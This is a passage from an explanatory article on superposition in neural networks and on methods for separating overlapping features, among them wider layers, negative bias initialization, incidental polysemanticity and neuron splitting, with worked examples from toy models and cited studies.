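# Methods for separating features in superposition: wider layers, sparse autoencoders, and penalties on overlap and joint firing

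## What superposition is and what it would take to undo it

In artificial neural networks, superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French". The layer represents each feature as a direction. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some feature directions overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up traces of others.

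Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain trained networks by taking their internal computation apart. Individual neurons are hard to use as the parts because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them.

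Superposition is the leading explanation for such neurons. Earlier papers had speculated about it, and compressed sensing had long dealt with a similar problem, recovering a long list of mostly zeros from a short list of numbers. The question of how to represent each feature separately goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which produced superposition in small networks where every feature was known and then listed possible ways to remove it.

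### Features as directions

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its activations. If the list has m entries, it is a vector h in an m-dimensional space, and m is the width of the layer. The usual assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that this vector is a weighted sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d = Σ f_i w_i

Here f_i is the value of feature i on this input (zero if the feature is absent) and w_i is its feature direction, the vector along which the network writes that value. With the d directions as the columns of a matrix W, the sum becomes h = Wf. The best-known support for the assumption comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Only the last step, writing the value along its direction, has to be linear. The rule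 by which a network decides that a text is in French may be arbitrarily complicated.

A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with the one that defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular. It also reflects a hope that enough width would separate the features by itself.

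The simplest way to read feature i back out of h is to take the dot product with its direction:

w_i·h = |w_i|² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) f_j

The first term is the signal. The sum after it is interference, the contribution of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with w_i. The dot products form the d-by-d Gram matrix WᵀW, which has the squared lengths of the directions on its diagonal and the overlaps everywhere else. If WᵀW were the identity matrix, every feature would be recovered exactly. But its rank cannot exceed m, so it cannot be the identity when there are more features than dimensions.

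An m-dimensional space holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. A wide layer can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions, with little overlap between any two of them.

The current definition of superposition has two conditions, because overlap alone does not make a useful code. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take it from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction has a non-zero dot product with at least one other, and if a single decoder can recover the value of every feature to within a stated tolerance. A decoder is any function from h back to the feature values, and the tolerance limits the share of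 each feature's variance that it can leave unexplained. Two features can meet both conditions even in a layer with more dimensions than features, so Shi and colleagues also count the recoverable features per dimension. A count above one means that the layer holds more features than it could if their directions were all perpendicular.

### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues isolates the problem of storage. Its input is a list of feature values, f, each of which is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model multiplies f by W, which maps it to fewer dimensions, then multiplies by Wᵀ, adds a bias vector b, and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is ReLU(WᵀWf + b), and training reduces the squared difference between output and input, with more weight on the more important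 features.

A model with five features and two dimensions represents more of the features as they become sparser. When the features are always active, it represents only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represents four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represents all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

For five directions of length 1 at steps of 72°, the Gram matrix looks like this:

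| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **w₁** | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| **w₂** | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| **w₃** | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| **w₄** | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| **w₅** | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The five readings are then the first column of the table. The ReLU sets both readings of −0.81 to 0, which leaves a false reading of 0.31 on each of the two neighbours. A negative bias can remove those as well, but it also shrinks the true reading, so the model uses longer vectors to compensate. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a lone feature at 1 comes back as exactly 1 and its neighbours as 0, but a lone feature at 0.5 comes back as 0.28.

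If features 1 and 3 are both active at 1, their vectors add up to 0.62 times w₂, which is the same vector that feature 2 produces alone at 0.62, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs. If all five features are equally active, their vectors cancel to zero and give the same vector as an empty input.

Sparsity makes such collisions rare. If each of five independent features is active 10% of the time, about 8% of inputs have two or more active at once. This rises to 26% if each is active 20% of the time (80% sparsity), and to 100% if the features are dense, meaning always active.

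### Why the overlap pays

Shi and colleagues work out the tradeoff in a smaller case. Two features, each either 0 or 1 and each active with probability p, share one dimension as opposites, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU applied to h recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers the second. Both readings are wrong when both features are active, which happens with probability p², so the total expected error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as zero gives an expected error of p. Sharing has a lower expected error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it.

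The ReLU is essential to this result. Without it, a feature causes an error on its partner whenever it is active, even if the partner is inactive. The best linear decoder for the shared dimension explains half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues reach the same conclusion by splitting a linear model's loss into a term that falls as the model represents more features and a term that grows with the squared overlaps. Beyond the m-th feature, the second term always cancels the gain from adding another. With a ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active at a time.

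*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves how large the advantage of overlap can become in a close variant of the toy model, which has no bias, takes inputs that are symmetric around zero, and replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube. A linear model, or one with perpendicular directions, can reduce the loss by at most order pm. With overlapping directions and a cubic activation, the reduction reaches order pm³ if there are more than m³ features and p is no larger than about 1/m³. So when inputs are very sparse, a layer without overlap would store only a small fraction of what it otherwise could.

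All of this treats interference as noise, which is reasonable when features occur independently. Prieto and colleagues studied features that occur together. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of a Wikipedia corpus and trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder to compress those records. Words that often appear together ended up with directions that reinforce each other. For example, the presence of "December" increases the output for "Christmas", which is correct in the many chunks that contain both. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle. Related words clustered strongly at 200 dimensions and more weakly at 800, but the clusters returned at 800 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

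The penalty favours this arrangement, which exploits correlations, because its total squared length is only about m. Filtering out noise with a ReLU takes a direction of about unit length for every feature, for a total near d. Some of the overlap in a real network may therefore be useful, and a method that forces all directions apart would remove that overlap too.

### How much of a dimension a feature gets

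The Gram matrix also yields a score for each feature. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

where the sum runs over all features, i included. The numerator is the squared overlap of the direction with itself and the denominator is its squared overlap with everything. A direction perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, and a feature that the layer ignores has capacity 0 by convention. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the same quantity as "feature dimensionality".

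For one vector of the pentagon, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)², which is 2.5 with unrounded values, so the capacity is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. This is the maximum, because the capacities in a layer never sum to more than its width (a related lower bound applies to the total overlap). Features in opposite pairs have capacity 1/2, those in a triangle 2/3 and those in a tetrahedron 3/4. In the trained toy models, capacities clustered at these fractions.

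Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best way to divide capacity among independent features in a small model with quadratic activations. The most important features each get a full dimension, the least important get nothing, and those in between share dimensions, with capacity divided so that a little more would reduce the loss equally whichever of them received it. Features share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare large values, exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve; otherwise, each gets a full dimension or none. Sparse features usually have high kurtosis.

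The capacity score depends only on the geometry of the feature vectors. A vector in the pentagon has capacity 0.4 whether its feature fires on one input in a thousand or on every input, even though the decoder works well in the first case and fails in the second.

### Separate directions and separate neurons

Polysemantic neurons led researchers to superposition, but they can occur without it. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents two features, with one feature on each neuron's axis. If both directions are rotated by 45°, so that w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), the first neuron's activation becomes 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and the second's becomes 0.71(f₁ + f₂), so both neurons respond to both features. Yet w₁·w₂ is still zero, WᵀW is still the identity, each capacity is still 1, and rotating back by 45° restores one feature per neuron with nothing lost. *Distributed Representations* (Olah,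 2023), an informal note, calls this the trivial sense in which a representation can be distributed over many neurons. No rotation can give each feature in the pentagon its own axis, because there are five features and only two axes.

A method can try to give each feature its own direction, which removes overlap, or its own neuron, which also aligns the directions with the neurons. The stricter goal makes sense only where something distinguishes the neurons from other directions. A ReLU does this because it acts on each neuron's value separately. Nothing comparable happens in a transformer's residual stream, the running sum that its layers read from and add to. One could rotate that whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and have the same model. There is therefore no particular reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful, and only the directions are worth looking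 for.

Rotation is one of several ways neurons can become polysemantic even when there are few features. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a four-neuron network that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural solution combines approximations to (x + y)² and (x − y)², so its neurons respond to both inputs even though the network has only two quantities to represent. According to the post, a method can succeed on such cases and still be useless against superposition. Much work on "disentangled" representations, for instance, assumes fewer underlying variables than dimensions.

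The post offers no example from a real model, and its author expects superposition to explain a substantial part of observed polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much superposition and other causes each contribute in a trained model. A drop in the number of polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence that a method has reduced superposition. The Gram matrix would show whether it had, but can be computed only when the feature directions are known.

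### Three ways out

The original reason for wanting to undo superposition was safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say with confidence that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users. Searching for one suspicious feature at a time cannot support such a claim, because the dangerous feature may be one nobody thought to look for. A complete list of the model's features would be a large step towards supporting it.

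In a network with one feature per neuron, the list of neurons is already the list of features. With superposition, a full list of feature directions would make it possible, with high probability, to unfold the activations into those of a larger network without overlap. The paper therefore counts any method that produces this list as a solution. Overlap also affects simpler checks. If a monitor compares a model's activations with those recorded during known deception, an unrelated feature whose direction partly overlaps with theirs can raise the similarity.

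The paper names three routes:

- **Train a model without superposition.** In the toy models this is easy: a penalty on the sum of the absolute hidden activations removes the overlap, at the price of a higher loss. The price could be steep in a language model, where many features, such as a reference to a little-known person, occur less than once in a million words. On the other hand, computation rather than the number of neurons is what limits a real model, and an architecture that spends little on inactive neurons might afford many more of them.
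- **Find an overcomplete basis afterwards.** The model stays as it is, and the analyst looks for a set of directions, more numerous than the dimensions, from which sparse combinations rebuild the activations. The model's performance cannot suffer. But the number of directions to look for is unknown, the calculation is enormous, and nothing in the model's training has pushed it towards less overlap.
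- **Combine the two.** Training reduces superposition or makes the features easier to find, and a second stage recovers the directions that still overlap.

A year later Bricken and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2022 paper, reported that they had given up on the first route. They had eliminated superposition by making activations so sparse that only one neuron could fire at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

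Their explanation uses a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the model predicts A's word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

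Under the two-clause definition, this is no longer superposition, but only because the features can't be recovered. A and B now produce identical activations, so later layers cannot separate them. The two features overlap completely, sharing a single direction, so the absence of superposition in this sense does not guarantee that each feature has its own direction, let alone its own neuron.

The argument applies to cross-entropy, the loss on predicted probabilities used to train language models. Under squared error, the two arrangements can have equal loss, or the monosemantic one can have lower loss. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes would not produce fully monosemantic language models. They turned to the second route, training a small separate network with squared error to reconstruct the activations of a finished model.

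## Adding neurons to a layer

The most direct remedy for a shortage of neurons is to add more. In the one-neuron example that Bricken and colleagues used to argue against architectural solutions, the neuron does better by firing for both A and B because the model has no second neuron for B. With three neurons, the model could use one each for A, B and C, represent D by having none of them fire, and predict every next word correctly. At least some of the pressure towards polysemantic neurons therefore comes from having too few neurons.

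A designer can widen a transformer by widening its residual stream or by adding neurons to its feedforward layers. Each feedforward layer reads the stream through one matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU to each neuron's value, and writes the result back through a second matrix. The layer can have any number of neurons, regardless of the stream's width.

Extra neurons can separate features that overlap in the layer's input. Suppose a two-dimensional stream carries the five features of the pentagon and is the input to a layer of five neurons, with neuron i computing ReLU(w_i·h − 0.31). If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the subtraction removes the false readings on its two neighbours, and only neuron 1 fires, at 0.69. Each feature now has its own neuron, although the stream still has two dimensions. The separation comes from the threshold, because before the ReLU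 the five values are linear functions of a two-dimensional vector and overlap as much as the feature directions do.

The layer can't recover information that the stream has lost. When features 1 and 3 are active together, they still produce the same vector as a weaker feature 2, so neuron 2 fires and neurons 1 and 3 don't.

### Two neurons for every feature

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained a larger version of this arrangement. Their data had 512 features, each active on one sample in 64 with a random strength between 0 and 1, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix P compressed the 512 feature values, f, into 64 numbers, which play the part of the stream. The network then computed

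h = ReLU(L₁Pf + b), y = L₂h

with 1,024 neurons in h. Training adjusted L₁, L₂ and the biases b to reduce the squared difference between the output y and the original features f. Since P never changed, the features overlapped in the input throughout, and only the hidden neurons could pull them apart.

The researchers could score every neuron because they knew the true features. They activated each feature alone at full strength, then divided each neuron's largest response by the sum of all its responses. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two features scores 0.5. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

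Runs that differed only in learning rate, the size of the training steps, reached the same loss with very different neurons, so the loss alone cannot distinguish the resulting networks. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic and fired for most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one dedicated neuron each and 5 had two. The other 4 had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999, just below the threshold. Because the neurons changed little once the loss had levelled off, Jermyn and colleagues weakly believed that the solutions lie in separate basins, with no path of equal loss between them.

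Some features have two neurons, which shows that a feature can use more than one. A single ReLU neuron outputs zero up to a threshold and rises linearly above it. The threshold discards weak readings, which are more likely to come from interference than from the feature itself. A second neuron adds another bend to the curve, so the output stays at zero for weak readings, climbs steeply through the range where the source is unclear, and then follows the true value closely.

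### Starting with silent neurons

In the trained networks, the monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. This fits the pentagon example, where the negative bias blocks interference too weak to exceed the threshold. Jermyn and colleagues applied this observation in training by starting all biases near −1.

At that point, the typical input to a neuron is no larger than about √(1/64), or 0.125, so no neuron fires. Neurons that do not fire receive no gradient, so training would stall. The researchers therefore applied weight decay to the biases alone, which moved them slowly towards zero until some neurons began to fire and training could proceed normally. They switched the decay off for the second half of the run so that the final network would be a minimum of the original loss.

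With this negative starting bias, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tried, with a loss comparable to before. The exact bias mattered little as long as it was negative and larger in magnitude than the typical input. The method also worked with GeLU, a smoother function than ReLU, but the starting bias had to be close to −1. A penalty on activations, the more standard way to encourage sparse firing, gave a similar number of monosemantic neurons with a slightly higher loss.

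The method is fragile, however. In a harder task, the network received the compressed difference between two lists of features and had to output the absolute value of each entry. Several networks remained largely polysemantic despite their negative initial biases, even though the more monosemantic solutions had a lower loss. Slower decay helped, probably because fast decay moves the biases out of the useful range before the network has learned the task. It also made training longer.

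Some polysemantic neurons survived even in the best cases. Each network trained on the first task with the −1 start kept exactly 65 neurons with positive biases, which responded to large numbers of features. This number grew with the width of the input, from 33 for 32 dimensions to 130 for 128. Together, these neurons compute a nearly linear function that adds a small multiple of each feature's strength to its output, which corrects for the thresholds of the other neurons. A feature may be present even when its reading is weak, so the best estimate is slightly above zero.

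A linear map through 64 dimensions has a rank of at most 64, so the network gains nothing by using many more than 64 neurons for this job. Jermyn and colleagues could not explain the 65th neuron. If their account is right, widening the layer would not remove the band, because the stream's dimension sets the band's size.

### How much width is enough

The loss fell as the layer grew, until the neurons outnumbered the 512 features. After that, adding neurons hardly changed the loss and mostly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. The negative start had no effect on the loss in layers of 16 to 128 neurons, raised it slightly in layers of 256 to 512, and lowered it in wider layers. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that polysemantic neurons compensate for a network having too few neurons.

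A shortage of neurons does not always lead features to share them; the loss function also matters. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained networks with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. Raising the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, produced a shared code in which each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

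Extra neurons also can't compensate for too many features being active at once. When Jermyn and colleagues made features more frequent while keeping 1,024 neurons, monosemantic neurons began to disappear at an average of 16 active features per sample, a quarter of the 64 input dimensions. At about 128 active features, almost none remained. Results from compressed sensing suggest that this happens because a network can recover features exactly from 64 numbers only if far fewer than 64 are active, and can only approximate them otherwise.

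Each added neuron also needs its own connections to the input and the output, so the layer's computation grows in proportion to its width. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by deleting connections at random before training and keeping the pattern fixed. Even modest deletion raised the loss so much that a dense layer did better with the same amount of computation. They called this a naive form of sparsity and left better forms to later work.

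### Features that share a neuron by chance

Neurons can become polysemantic even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to the network's random initial weights.

Their model is a ReLU autoencoder like that of Elhage and colleagues, except that it has at least as many hidden neurons as features and its loss includes a penalty on the sum of the absolute hidden activations. Every training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The weights that connect feature i to the neurons form its direction w_i, which starts out spread thinly over all the neurons.

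Two forces then concentrate it. The reconstruction loss makes each weight grow in proportion to its current size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Leaving out constant factors and the influence of other features, a weight of size |w| changes at the rate

(1 − |w_i|²)|w| − λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Weights larger than λ/(1 − |w_i|²) grow and smaller ones shrink. As w_i approaches length 1, this threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until one neuron is left. It is usually the neuron to which the feature happened to have the strongest connection at the start.

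Two features may start with the same strongest neuron. With k neurons, the probability of this is 1/k for any given pair. With d features there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is d(d − 1)/(2k).

When two features collide on a neuron, the outcome depends on the signs of their weights. If the signs match, each feature produces a false output for the other, and training drives the weaker one off the neuron. If the signs differ, one feature pushes the neuron's value up and the other pushes it down. The ReLU at the output then removes the false output, as it did for the opposite pairs in the earlier toy models. Because there is no error to correct, training leaves both features on the neuron. About half of the collisions are of this second kind, which leaves roughly d²/4k polysemantic neurons at the end of training.

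Lecomte and colleagues tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the formula, including the factor of one quarter. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest layer and 4 in the widest. To bring the expected number below one, a layer needs more than d²/4 neurons for d features, which is 16,384 for 256 features and 250 billion for a million. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) has a similar requirement in its proof that a sparse autoencoder can recover features. One step assumes at least d² neurons, so that every feature is very likely to start with a neuron to itself.

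These numbers probably overstate the problem for realistic data. A shared neuron causes no errors in this experiment only because no input contains two features. If both of a neuron's features can be active at once, their contributions cancel and the network makes an error, which training can reduce by separating them. It is unclear how often two features must be active together before training separates them, and many pairs of unrelated features in real text may almost never occur together. In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, where about eight features were active at once, twice as many neurons as features was enough for nearly every feature to get its own neuron.

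The formula would predict 64 shared neurons for their layer of 1,024, which is close to the 65 they found only by coincidence. Their count changes with the input width, which is not in the formula, and their polysemantic neurons respond to many features instead of two.

Features line up with individual neurons because of the activation penalty, but the penalty also ties each feature to one neuron early in training, and an unlucky match can become permanent. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. When the problem is due to chance, a different initialization might help more than a wider layer.

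### Wider streams in language models

All of these toy layers could afford at least one neuron per feature. A language model probably represents far more features than its stream has dimensions, and extra width then makes the overlaps smaller without ending them. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start from a known bound. Among d vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, with d at least as large as m, the largest overlap satisfies

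max |w_i·w_j| ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

The right-hand side is zero when d = m and approaches 1/√m when d is much larger than m. In that case, even the best arrangement has overlaps of about 1/√m. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions reduces the overlap from 0.022 to 0.016 and halves its square, which determines the squared error from interference.

Liu and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 10,240 features and used weight decay to control how many of them each network represented. With ordinary decay, a network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions, and an added dimension let it represent one more of the common features. With negative decay, which pushes every feature vector towards length 1, the network represented all the features, and an added dimension reduced the overlaps among them. Under negative decay, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number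 of dimensions, for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Only the more frequent features reached overlaps close to the bound, and rarer features overlapped more. The number of features near the bound grew roughly as m²/2, where m is the layer's width. By this estimate, doubling the width makes room for about four times as many well-separated features.

Liu and colleagues tested whether language models behave like the toy model, using four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or word fragment, as a feature. Its direction was the vector that the model's last layer compares with the stream to score that token as the next one. There are more than fifty thousand tokens and at most several thousand dimensions, so the vectors must overlap. Their mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, although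 Liu and colleagues describe the data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them. The part of the models' loss that depends on width fell as m to the power −0.91, close to the toy model's prediction of −1.

This is weak evidence about how training arranges features. Vectors in random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the trend could appear without any arrangement. Tokens are only a stand-in for features such as "the text is in French", and the test concerns the width of the stream, not the number of feedforward neurons. Shi and colleagues add that measurements of the last layer do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The lower bound, however, is a theorem that applies whenever there are more directions than dimensions, so adding width can't remove all overlap until there is a dimension for every feature.

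Liu and colleagues found that, in their toy models, networks with more superposition had a lower loss at the same width. They suggest training methods that encourage superposition, in the hope that small models could then match larger ones. Interpretability researchers who want less overlap between features would be working against that gain.

### The price of one neuron per feature

Nobody knows how many features a language model has. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 candidate features, or 256 per neuron. They chose that number rather than measuring it, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

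A feedforward layer with k neurons, reading from a stream of width m, has 2mk weights, not counting biases. With m = 4,096 and k = 16,384, that is 134 million. Multiplying the number of neurons by 256 gives 4.2 million neurons and 34 billion weights. A model with 32 such layers would have 1.1 trillion weights in its feedforward layers alone. A standard layer would also use all its weights on every token, because it has to compute each neuron's dot product with the stream before the ReLU can set that neuron's output to zero.

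Widening the stream adds even more weights. If the feedforward layer stays four times as wide as the stream, it has 8m² weights for a stream of width m, so a stream 256 times as wide would need 65,536 times as many.

A layer can need far fewer neurons if its features share them. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on networks whose output features are each active when two particular input features are both active. If no more than two inputs are active at a time, a network with shared neurons can compute any d such features exactly with on the order of √d log d neurons, while a layer with one neuron per output would need d. For a million outputs, √d is 1,000, although the logarithm and constant factors raise the actual number of neurons.

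Adler and Shavit also prove that one cannot do much better. A single network design of fixed depth and precision that can compute any such list by changing its weights needs a width of order √(d log d). Storing the answers takes only on the order of log d dimensions. Computing features therefore requires much more width than storing them, but still far less than one neuron per feature. Insisting on one neuron per feature may make a network much wider than necessary, although the result does not show that training finds these efficient networks.

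Jermyn and Schiefer also worked on the 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues, which argues against architectural solutions. Its argument concerns cross-entropy loss, whereas the toy networks minimized squared error. The argument is much weaker when neurons outnumber features, as the three-neuron version of the example illustrates. But with anything like 256 features per neuron, a standard language model would have far too few neurons for that exception to apply.

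*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) cites the toy results on incidental polysemanticity as evidence that a shortage of neurons is not the only cause of mixed responses. It then examines how measurements of mixed responses can mislead, since inputs that seem to show a neuron responding to several concepts may simply share a word with several meanings. Lecomte and colleagues had called for measuring how much performance a realistic network must lose to avoid polysemantic neurons.

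Widening a layer adds parameters and compute, so other researchers have looked for ways to add neurons while limiting one or the other. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), which cites the two toy studies, adds neurons while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed. Mixture-of-experts models add many neurons but run only a small share of them on each token.

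## Adding neurons without adding weights or computation

If computation is the real limit on a model, as Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022, superposition may be less useful than it seems. Suppose two features are each active on 1% of inputs and never occur together. One shared neuron would be active on 2% of inputs, and two dedicated neurons would be active on 1% each. A standard layer computes inactive neurons too, so the second neuron doubles the computation. If a model used computation only for active neurons, both arrangements would need the same amount, and the model would gain nothing from having the features share a neuron.

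Elhage and colleagues thought this ideal was too optimistic for real networks. Mixture-of-experts models still come closer to it than standard models, because they can skip neurons an input doesn't need, such as neurons for German text when the input is French. Superposition and mixture-of-experts models both exploit the fact that most features are absent most of the time, so Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition.

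### Splitting neurons at a fixed number of weights

Kong and colleagues limit the number of nonzero weights instead of the computation. Their procedure, Fixed Parameter Expansion, spreads the weights of a trained network over more neurons:

1. Train an ordinary network with one hidden layer until it has nearly converged, which takes 25 passes through the data.
2. Replace each hidden neuron with α copies that keep its bias and its output weights.
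3. Divide the neuron's inputs among the copies, so that each input weight survives in exactly one of them.
4. Delete the smallest weights in the network until the number of nonzero weights is back to what it was, since step 2 duplicated the output weights.
5. Train for another 25 passes with the deleted weights held at zero, and give the unsplit network the same extra training for comparison.

For example, a network with 32 inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output has 256 input weights and eight output weights, or 264 weights (ignoring biases). With α = 2, it becomes a network of 16 neurons with 16 inputs each. It still has 256 input weights but now has 16 output weights, so step 4 deletes eight weights. After the split, the ReLU acts on two partial sums instead of one full sum. This changes what the network computes, so it needs more training afterwards.

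Kong and colleagues tested the procedure on a logical task with known features. The 32 inputs form eight groups of four, called clauses, and each clause counts as one feature. The correct answer is "true" if all four inputs of at least one clause are on. A neuron can detect a clause if it has positive weights on the four inputs and a negative bias that keeps it inactive unless all four are on.

The unsplit network with eight neurons answered 78.7% of test cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It showed this pattern of weights clearly for only four of the eight clauses. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised accuracy to 88.7%, and splitting with each clause's inputs kept together raised it to 99.4%. The clause-aware split requires knowing the true features, which an analyst of a real network doesn't, so the random split better indicates what the method could do in practice.

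### Fewer collisions, but also fewer complete clauses

Kong and colleagues explain the gain by counting collisions. A collision occurs when one neuron receives all the inputs of two clauses, so training can pull its weights in two directions. In the unsplit network, every neuron receives every input, so each of the eight neurons has 28 collisions, one for each pair of clauses, for a total of 224.

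After a random split, each neuron receives a fraction 1/α of the inputs. Two clauses of k inputs each have 2k inputs between them, and the probability that a given neuron receives all of them is about (1/α)^(2k). There are α times as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions changes by a factor of

α · α^(−2k) = α^(−(2k−1))

With α = 2 and k = 4, the factor is 1/128, which would reduce the 224 collisions to 1.75. This formula assumes many inputs, and with only 32, an exact calculation gives about 0.5 collisions.

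The formula counts only opportunities for interference, because a neuron in the unsplit network can avoid a collision by learning weights of zero for one of the clauses. The formula also doesn't account for clauses that no single neuron can detect after splitting, since a neuron must receive all four of a clause's inputs to detect it by itself. A random half of 32 inputs contains a given clause about 5% of the time, so after a random split into 16 neurons, there is a roughly 43% chance that no neuron receives all of a given clause.

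Kong and colleagues calculate that a network needs more than about α^(k−1) ln(C/ε) neurons before the split to keep the chance of missing any of C clauses below ε. For eight clauses and a 5% chance, that is 41 neurons, but their test network had eight. Missed clauses probably account for much of the gap between the random and the clause-aware split.

### How much of the gain is just more room

Kong and colleagues also measured capacity, the share of a dimension that each feature gets. With eight clauses, the total capacity was 3.9 in the unsplit networks, 6.8 after a random split and 7.0 after a clause-aware split. The total can't exceed the number of neurons or the number of features, so eight clauses limit it to 8 in all three cases, and a higher limit can't explain the gain.

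With 32 clauses, the unsplit networks had a total capacity of 7.7, close to the limit of 8 for eight neurons, so they could hardly improve without more neurons. The clause-aware split raised the total to 16.9. This exceeds the limit for 16 neurons, so these networks must have used the larger of the study's two expansion factors, α = 4, which gives 32 neurons and a limit of 32. Total capacity more than doubled, but the share of the limit used fell from nearly all to about half.

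Extra width also increases capacity below the ceiling. Eight random directions have a total capacity of about 4.5 in eight dimensions and about 6.6 in 32 dimensions, because random directions overlap less in a larger space. The measured rise with eight clauses, from 3.9 to about 7, is not much larger, so most of it is about what one would expect from the added neurons even if training had done nothing to arrange the features.

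Total capacity is also a poor guide to which split works better. With eight clauses, the two kinds of split had nearly equal capacity, but the clause-aware one was consistently more accurate. Kong and colleagues also report the average cosine similarity between the weight vectors of different neurons, which fell from 0.29 to between 0.15 and 0.17. Part of that drop is automatic, because copies of the same neuron share no inputs and so their weight vectors are perpendicular from the start.

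In a third, more direct measurement, Kong and colleagues traced the connections that helped detect the satisfied clause in each test case, then counted how many of them served two or more clauses. Clause-aware networks generally had a smaller share of such connections than unsplit networks.

### Results on images

The true features of images are unknown, so Kong and colleagues could measure only accuracy and the overlap between neurons. In one series of tests, a small classifier sorted CIFAR-100 images into 100 categories. Its inputs were numerical descriptions of the images from CLIP, a pretrained image model. The table shows accuracy in percent for the unsplit network, a random split with separate inputs, and a control in which the copies of a neuron could share inputs.

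| Neurons before the split | Unsplit | Separate inputs | Shared inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| 64 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.1 |

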